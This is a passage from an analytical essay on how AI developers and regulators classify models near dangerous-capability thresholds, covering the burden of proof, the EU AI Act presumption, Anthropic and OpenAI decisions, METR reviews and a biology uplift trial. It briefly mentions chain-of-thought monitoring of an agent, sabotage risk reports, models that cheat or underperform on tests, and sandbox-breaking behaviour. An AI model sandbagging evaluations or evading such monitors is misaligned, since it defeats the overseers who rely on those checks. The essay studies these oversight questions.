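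Because the inputs are so rough, a range of break-even points is more useful than a single figure, which would be falsely precise. If plausible estimates of the break-even point run from 1% to 8%, a model with a 30% chance of being above the threshold should get the safeguards and a model with a 0.1% chance should not. A model with a 5% chance falls within the range, so it remains a close call.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Safeguards mostly burden the developer, whereas an attack would mostly harm other people. If the developer would bear only 5 of the 50 units, a purely self-interested developer would put the break-even point at 40% instead of 4%. This is a good reason not to leave the treatment of borderline models entirely to the developer.

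### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence that side needs to win. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution and set a high standard, largely because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. In the example above, the imbalance is reversed, since a missed danger causes a loss of 50 units and an unnecessary safeguard causes a loss of 2.

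A framework can require the developer to show that its model is below the threshold, as version 2.2 did. To match the 4% calculation, the developer would have to show that the model is at least 96% likely to be below it. One advantage of this rule is that it puts the burden on the party that has the model, the test logs and the people who built it. It also gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because a lack of evidence means heavier safeguards. Its weakness is that the same company usually produces the evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

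A framework could instead require a critic to show that the model is above the threshold. If the standard were "more likely than not", a model with a 40% chance of being above would stay on the lighter tier, and the developer would save 2 units while creating an expected loss of 20. Lowering the critic's standard to 4% would fix this in theory, but outsiders may not have enough access to show even a 4% chance, and the developer would gain by testing and publishing less.

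When a model is borderline because the definition is imprecise, the burden of proof decides how it is classified. If acceptable cut-offs run from 20 to 200 extra successes, a developer cannot show that checkpoint 60 is below the level, and a critic cannot show that it is above. Putting the burden on the developer therefore has the same effect as a cut-off at 20, and putting it on the critic has the same effect as a cut-off at 200. A company that assigns the burden partly defines "significant", even if it never specifies what the word means.

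A rebuttable presumption is a compromise between these arrangements. Some measurable sign puts a model in the dangerous class by default, without anyone having to prove what the model can do. The developer can then try to show that the model doesn't belong there.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act has a special class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That would be an awkward test to apply directly, so the law presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point (arithmetic) operations. (Compute is only a rough stand-in for danger.)

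The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines how a provider can contest the presumption:

1. The provider estimates the training compute before it starts the main run. If the total will exceed 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which may be well before training ends.
2. Along with the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission expects benchmark results or forecasts of them, and advises providers to add details such as the model's size, design and training data.
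3. The Commission decides whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Before rejecting them, it has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.
4. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end once it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the model counts as having posed systemic risk ever since it met the condition.

The guidelines place the burden of producing evidence on the provider, and the legal text, the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the provider's arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". Submitting them does not suspend the provider's duties, so a borderline model remains subject to the stricter rules while its classification is disputed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents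 and protecting the model from theft.

The Commission also will not exempt a model on the grounds that its safeguards work. A provider can use good filters to fulfil its duties, but it cannot cite them as proof that the duties do not apply. This rule separates a model's classification from the adequacy of its safeguards.

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must then justify the designation using criteria in an annex to the Act, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The burden of proof therefore lies with the provider above the threshold and with the Commission below it. This avoids the fallacy of inferring that a model is safe because it didn't meet a rule for identifying dangerous ones.

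The compute threshold is attractive mainly because it is easy to check and hard to dispute. But a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations differs very little from one trained with 1.01 × 10^25, and a provider's estimate may not be accurate enough to tell them apart. The class that the threshold is meant to identify, the "most advanced models", is vaguer still, and the European Commission expects the bar for it to change over time. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, and so builds the uncertainty into the law without resolving it. That seems right about the category, but a presumption is useful because it assigns duties while the category remains uncertain.

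The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since that date the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Under an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, any Commission decision demanding access to a model must specify the technical means and the time limit. Access matters most below 10^25 operations, where the Commission has to produce the evidence.

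### What precaution costs

The obvious objection to putting the burden on developers is that it harms legitimate users, since filters that stop a would-be poisoner will also stop some toxicologists. The objection is stronger if developers have to rule out danger completely. A model that fails every test for dangerous capabilities might still have them, so a developer that needed certainty would have to treat every model as above the threshold. The label would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and the developer would spend as much on protecting harmless models as dangerous ones.

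A standard of proof prevents the most extreme version of this. At a break-even point of 4%, any model that is more than 96% likely to be below the threshold keeps the lighter tier, and many small or old models would qualify easily. This helps less when the stakes are higher. If the safeguards would avert a loss of 1,000 units at a cost of 2, the developer has to be 99.8% confident that the model is below the threshold, and a survey of 16 employees cannot support that confidence. Most models near the frontier would then count as above the threshold, which is inconvenient but follows from those costs.

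Developers can also limit the burden on users. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. If Anthropic needed temporary measures before the full ASL-3 protections were ready, it planned to choose the adequate ones that least affected customers' experience. Unlike weight theft, a filter is also reversible, since the developer can relax it if better evidence arrives.

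Another option is to decide on each safeguard in a tier separately. Suppose that, in the same units, a filter costs 0.2 and averts a loss of 20 if the model is above the threshold, while a security overhaul costs 10 and averts a loss of 30. The filter is worth having once the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1%, and the overhaul only once it exceeds about 33%. A model with a 10% chance of being above it should therefore get the filter but not the overhaul. But outsiders would find it harder to check a separate calculation for each safeguard than to check whether a company had applied a published tier.

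None of these replies helps much when the heavier tier is a halt to development, as it is for OpenAI's Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. If a halt causes a loss of 40 units, and averts a loss of 50 when the model is above the threshold, it is worth imposing only when the chance that the model is above exceeds 80%. A rule that stopped development whenever a developer could not rule out the Critical level would also halt work on models that were very probably below it. Applying the same burden of proof at every level, as version 2.2 did, is therefore much harder to defend than applying it only at the first, unless the losses averted rise as fast as the losses the safeguards cause.

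## How developers have classified borderline models

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to classify models they could not clearly place below a threshold. The table lists the main decisions. "Treated as above" means that the developer applied the heavier safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the threshold.

| Date | What the developer classified | Threshold | Verdict | What followed |
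|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | Treated as above | ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level in biology | Treated as above | Safeguards for the High level |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cyber | Treated as above | Safeguards for the High level, with a dispute over one of them |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's AI R&D-4 | Below | A report on the risk of sabotage |
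| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Cannot rule out | Stricter internal security, and a pause for work that did not meet it |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Above | A restricted release |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | At CB-1, below CB-2 | ASL-3 protections or better |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated R&D threshold | Below, with uncertainty | Release in two versions |
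| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's research as a whole | The same threshold | Met | A promise of further reports |

### Precaution in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established whether the model had passed the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, adopted that month, uncertainty about the threshold was enough to move a model to the higher standard. To meet the deployment half of the standard, the company built the classifiers it had planned.

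OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

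OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That classification led to the dispute, described earlier, over whether the framework required misalignment safeguards.

In these three cases, the developers gave up the argument that their models were below the relevant threshold. A precautionary classification needs only the claim that the developer cannot show the model to be below the threshold. That is far easier to support than a claim about what the model can or cannot do, but it doesn't establish the model's true level, and people can forget this once the label has been in use for a while. By August 2026, OpenAI was describing its previous models as having been "assessed at" the High level in cyber, without mentioning that it had classified at least one of them as High as a precaution.

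### A verdict of "below" with extra paperwork

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, it announced that it had determined the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

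If Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, the policy would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic wrote a similar document anyway. At the launch of Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, to avoid relying on the subjective assessments alone.

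A wrong label does less harm if the developer does much of the required work anyway. Still, the verdict fits awkwardly with version 2.2, under which Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Admitting that it was becoming less confident hardly shows that. Anthropic met much of the requirement by writing the report voluntarily, but it did not concede that the requirement applied, and a company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a rule.

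METR received an unredacted version of the sabotage report on 3 March, three weeks after the verdict. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved some parts.

METR was more critical of the wider Risk Report that Anthropic published later in February. In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey and objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. A company could overlook such a speed-up if it asks only whether a model can replace a researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

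### The "zone of ambiguity"

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 verdict, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 and published an assessment of how its thresholds had worked. It had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, and it did not think the science of testing was developed enough to give a decisive answer.

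Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

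When trials take longer than the time between releases, more testing may not settle a borderline case, even if only the facts are missing. If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a stronger model every three, each result will describe a model that customers have largely stopped using. The newest model's classification will therefore always be uncertain, even though a completed trial could resolve it.

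Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and rival developers to act too. When a model reached one, the company planned to show them its evidence. But the company's uncertainty in its precautionary decisions made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

The earlier cost calculation helps to explain why. If safeguards cost 2 units and avert a loss of 50, they are worth applying whenever the chance of that loss is above 4%. A government that sees a company apply them therefore learns only that the company puts the chance above 4%. If an industry-wide rule cost 20 units and averted the same loss, the government would need a chance above 40% to justify it. Such a rule would probably avert more than 50 units, which would lower that figure, but the government can't learn how much more from the company's decision.

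Besides ambiguity, Anthropic blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. Ambiguity may therefore not have been the main obstacle, and a clear verdict on whether a model had crossed a threshold might have achieved little more.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI took 25 days to move from uncertainty to a firm conclusion about Astra. In early August 2026, internal tests over a few days indicated large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day without giving scores, and said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

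OpenAI tightened security before it had decided how to classify Astra. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights. It also began monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working) wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training, and the monitors could call in security staff to interrupt risky behaviour. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

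These measures were much milder than the halt to development required at the Critical level, and light enough to be worth taking even if Critical capability was fairly unlikely.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra is the only model in this record that a developer definitely placed at a level it had earlier been unable to rule out. Stronger evidence is the obvious explanation, but looser wording may also have helped. OpenAI quoted the framework's full definition on 7 August but summarized it more loosely in September.

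### Verdicts by comparison

In September 2026, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting the CB-1 threshold (non-novel weapons) but not the CB-2 threshold (novel weapons). The model therefore needed ASL-3 protections or better, but not the wider coverage planned for CB-2.

Some of the evidence about CB-2 comes from an exercise in which teams of specialists used a model on demanding scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders then estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the company's next major model. The graders estimated 8.4 working days for the work done with Opus 5.5 and 15 for the work done with Mythos 5.2. If a working day is eight hours and the teams used the 16 hours that the card mentions, they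 worked about 4.2 times as fast with Opus 5.5 and 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 as they would have without a model.

Anthropic placed both models below CB-2 because speeding up work falls short of replacing one of the few experts able to guide a new weapons programme, and because no team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 also tended to misjudge how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair because, without an answer, Anthropic could repeat the mistake in the sorites argument by finding each new model only modestly better than the last and never deciding that one has reached the threshold.

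Comparison works better when the earlier model is the stronger one, because if it is below a threshold, the weaker model must be too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as past every threshold that it had treated earlier models as passing, and as below those that its Mythos model had not passed.

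Comparing a model with a more capable one supports a classification only if the model is also weaker at the relevant task. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 in virology, though it was less capable in other ways. An overall ranking is therefore a poor basis for classifying a model's biological weapons risk. A cheaper and faster model might also be more useful to an attacker who needs many attempts, even if each attempt is no better.

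### The prospectus and the system card

By August 2026, Anthropic was applying its newer threshold for AI research, which a company meets if AI replaces its research staff or doubles its pace of progress. According to an account of the August Risk Report carried by Webull, Claude was writing most of the code merged into Anthropic's products. The company still believed that its research was going less than twice as fast as it would without AI, so it placed its models below the threshold. But it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating.

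On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and its risks to investors before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of one of its warnings:

- On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. The amended prospectus also stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
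- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It specified that the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models, and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms the date of the last amendment, which also set a price range for the shares. The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, a version of it with stricter safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the AI-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

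Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It fitted a trend to these scores over time and estimated that progress was running at 1.88 times the earlier rate. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

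METR had published two reports on the same question four days earlier, after an 11-week investigation inside the company. The broader one was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used the same index and included unreleased Anthropic models. METR found that scores had been rising faster since October 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and that METR thought the true rate could be 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

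The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was about the August verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

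| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 |
| The private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| METR, data to October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, November | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimates differ in method and in the models they cover, but they put Anthropic close to the threshold. They also show how much the classification depended on the choice in version 3.1 to define the threshold by overall progress rather than researchers' productivity. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Self-reports of this kind are unreliable, but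 these would have to overstate productivity more than sixfold for it to have less than doubled.

### Whether the two statements conflict

Read literally, the two statements are about different things. Anthropic classified one model in the system card, but in the prospectus it classified its research as a whole, including what it expected from future models. Zinner concludes that both statements can be true, and this seems right, because a developer can expect future models to cross a threshold that its current model has not crossed.

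The prospectus matters more for safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling to meet the threshold, so a forecast is enough. The threshold's measures, such as logs of AI development, also apply to the company's work in general. Anthropic could be correct that Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the pace of progress and still have no grounds for omitting those measures. The evidence premise would hold for the model, but the closure premise would fail because this threshold does not depend on any single model.

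Mowshowitz argues that the verdict on Mythos 5.2 was wrong. He reasons that if the threshold is 2 and a third of the refits reach it, Anthropic cannot rule out that the threshold has been met. Based on her reading of the METR assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic could not rule it out, and under the burden of proof in version 2.2, that would have been enough to treat the threshold as reached. But the standard that applied was "observe or expect", and people do not ordinarily expect an event they give a one-in-three chance. The refits also capture only the uncertainty in fitting the trend, so 32 out of 100 is at best a rough guide to the probability.

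The choice of baseline gives Anthropic some further support, because one of the policy's two baselines is the rate the company would expect now without significant help from AI. METR's central figures put progress at 1.9 times the old rate, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. Other causes therefore account for 0.18 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the rate would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). However, AI was probably already helping before October 2025. If so, the old rate was too high a baseline and the true multiple is larger.

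It is also unclear which version of a model the system card covers. Mowshowitz says that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR called Model 3, and that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate of 1.9 also included Model 4, which had finished training by October. A threshold about research inside the company should depend on the models its researchers use. The "future models" in the prospectus might therefore include some that already existed, but Anthropic did not identify them.

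It is sensible to let a verdict rest on expectations, because a trend in test scores reveals an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had just admitted to missing one in this way. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

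The kind of document may also have influenced the verdicts. A company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus can face legal claims from investors, so it has a reason to disclose anything that might count. A system card accompanies a product launch, which creates commercial pressure to reassure. This difference would help to explain why the more worrying verdict appeared first in the prospectus, though it does not make that verdict more accurate.

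### What followed the November verdict

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.2 because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that only vetted organisations could apply for access to Mythos itself, though business customers could use it through a code-scanning product. In Fable, classifiers blocked high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research, and an older model answered instead. Neither measure would slow research inside Anthropic.

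On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, adds that the company had moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, and might extend the delay after a review in January.

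The postponement seems to predate the threshold determination rather than respond to it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the original prospectus, filed 15 days before the determination, already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights. The 14-day wait is a more fitting response to the threshold, since it briefly interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can verify either measure, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule and decides which research counts as safety work.

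### Patterns in the record

Anthropic and OpenAI were quickest to stop arguing that a model was below a threshold when they could afford the heavier safeguards. Anthropic reported that it could put ASL-3 in place by itself at reasonable cost, and it treated doubt about a model's biology capabilities as a reason to do so. It also reported growing doubt about AI research capabilities, but still judged Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2 to be below that threshold. There are too few cases to tell whether the difference reflects the cost of the safeguards or stronger evidence about Anthropic's own research than about biology.

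No developer in the table later lowered a classification it had made as a precaution. This is odd if developers act on small chances of danger, because a company that took precautions whenever the chance reached 10% could expect up to nine in ten such models to turn out to be below the threshold. Developers may wait until danger is much more likely than that. More probably, they seldom revisit the classification, because a newer model has replaced the old one and keeping the safeguards is easier than proving them unnecessary.

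In its outside reviews, METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but doubted Anthropic's argument for that conclusion or its claim that the models were below the threshold. Reviewers and developers can therefore agree about a model's safety and still disagree about its classification, which suggests that a model's level is not a reliable guide to its danger.

Nobody can calculate from this record how often the developers classified models correctly. They chose the tests, interpreted the results and made the classifications themselves, and no independent body has classified the same models for comparison. A year without disaster is weak evidence, since one would expect it whether a precaution was unnecessary or successful. METR's investigation at Anthropic comes closest to an independent check. But METR published its review of the July models nearly four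 months after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had trained at least two more models.

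## Whether capability criteria track the hazard

A developer can define a threshold clearly, test a dangerous model well and classify it correctly, and still give it too little protection if the criteria pick out the wrong models. The developer wants to identify the models that would pose an unacceptable risk under the lighter tier of safeguards, but nobody can observe that property in advance. Developers therefore use a capability threshold as a stand-in for it, and they rely on further stand-ins to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

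### From computing power to harm

These stand-ins form a chain in which training compute predicts test scores, test scores indicate capability, capability gives people uplift, and uplift leads to harm. Each step relies on an assumption that can fail. A rule can use any part of the chain. For example, the EU's presumption uses compute, while OpenAI's indicative thresholds use test scores.

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail |
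|---|---|---|
| Compute to test score | More compute raises scores by a predictable amount | Better training methods raise scores without much more compute |
| Test score to capability | Models that score well can do the real task, and models that score badly cannot | The model cheats or underperforms, or the test leaves out part of the job |
| Capability to uplift | People can make use of what the model can do | Users ask the wrong questions, miss its mistakes, or could have got the same help elsewhere |
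| Uplift to harm | Some of the people who gain the ability will use it to do harm | Few users want to, or they lack materials, or someone stops them |

Anthropic's original policy called for tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this added little risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need numerical predictions later.

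The last step depends on much more than the model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a given period, so outcomes count for more if they are more likely or more harmful. On this definition a model has no fixed level of risk, because risk can change with how people deploy the model. The same weights would pose different risks on an isolated computer and on a public website.

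### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described a general version of this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). The conditions that trigger a rule seldom match its purpose exactly. His best-known example is a restaurant that bans dogs so that they won't annoy its customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out dogs that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about customers who shout.

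Schauer argued that people follow a rule only if they apply it even when it serves its purpose badly. A waiter who lets in any dog that seems quiet, despite a no-dogs rule, is judging afresh whether each dog will be annoying. That might work better if the waiter is a good judge of dogs, but a rule can work better if the waiter makes mistakes or wants a large tip from the owner.

In Schauer's terms, a capability threshold is over-inclusive if it catches harmless models and under-inclusive if it misses hazardous ones. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the same revision, the company downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching that level would now lead to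 more testing rather than automatically requiring the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that the level called for them. The company had decided that the old threshold was over-inclusive.

An example shows how to measure the two kinds of error. Suppose developers have released 20 models, and someone with perfect knowledge can tell which are hazardous. A model is hazardous if the lighter tier would not keep its risk acceptable.

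| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Below the threshold | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The threshold catches five of the six hazardous models, or 83%. But the below-threshold argument depends on how many of the cleared models are hazardous, which is 1 in 12, or about 8%. That is much better than the 30% chance for a model picked at random from all 20. Whether it is low enough depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, heavier safeguards cost 2 units and averted a loss of 50, so they were worth applying whenever the chance of danger exceeded 4%. If nothing else distinguished the 12 cleared models, it would be worth moving them all to the heavier tier, at a cost of 24 units, to avert the one loss of 50.

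The below-threshold argument can also get weaker while the catch rate stays the same. Suppose a later group of 20 models contains 12 hazardous ones. The threshold again catches five-sixths of them, or 10, and misses two. If it also clears six of the eight harmless models, eight models fall below the threshold, and two of those (25%) are hazardous. A threshold that worked acceptably when few models were hazardous could therefore become unreliable as models improve, even if it still catches the same share of hazardous ones.

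Nobody can fill in this table for real models. When a model above the threshold causes no harm, it is hard to tell whether strong safeguards prevented the harm or the model was never hazardous. A model below the threshold may be hazardous even though nobody has misused it yet. Developers therefore have to study each step in the chain separately.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most substantial public evidence on the step from capability to uplift. It reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 153 people in the Boston area who had very little experience of laboratory biology. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers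 switched off.

The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that used a harmless virus and together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no technical training beyond laboratory safety. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

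The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped people finish. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, although the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

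Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial boost.

How much danger a ratio implies depends on the rate it multiplies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For the three core tasks, the pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that means about 210 extra successes per 10,000 people, within a range from about 200 fewer to 890 more. The invented cut-offs for "significant help"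 in the earlier example ran from 20 to 200. Even if success at these tasks meant success at making a weapon, the largest trial of its kind could not have shown whether the models were above or below any of those cut-offs.

The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one complete project. These omissions make it hard to say how much AI would help someone make a real weapon. AI might help with buying equipment, for instance, or the additional obstacles might stop nearly everyone in both groups.

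### What the trial implies for knowledge tests

The models in the trial had done very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. A developer classifying them by those scores alone might have concluded that they could turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but the trial offers little support for that.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Some of the work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

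This gap weakens the argument that a model is above a threshold more than the argument that it is below one. If a model with excellent scores gives novices only modest help, a model with poor scores will probably give them even less. Knowledge tests would then tend to be over-inclusive, which leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones. There could be exceptions, because the tests measure only part of what makes a model useful. A model that watched a novice's hands through a camera and corrected each mistake might help more than a more knowledgeable one that only answered typed questions.

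The results also don't settle how much current models help. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and ended in August 2025. Anthropic had placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. The trial suggests that this may have been unnecessary at the time, but it is far too imprecise to establish that. By September 2026, Anthropic had classified Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting its threshold for non-novel weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer tools make fewer mistakes in biology and people are getting better at using AI. A developer that cited the trial as evidence that a late-2026 model was below a threshold would be assuming that more than a year of progress had made no difference.

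### The Hugging Face incident

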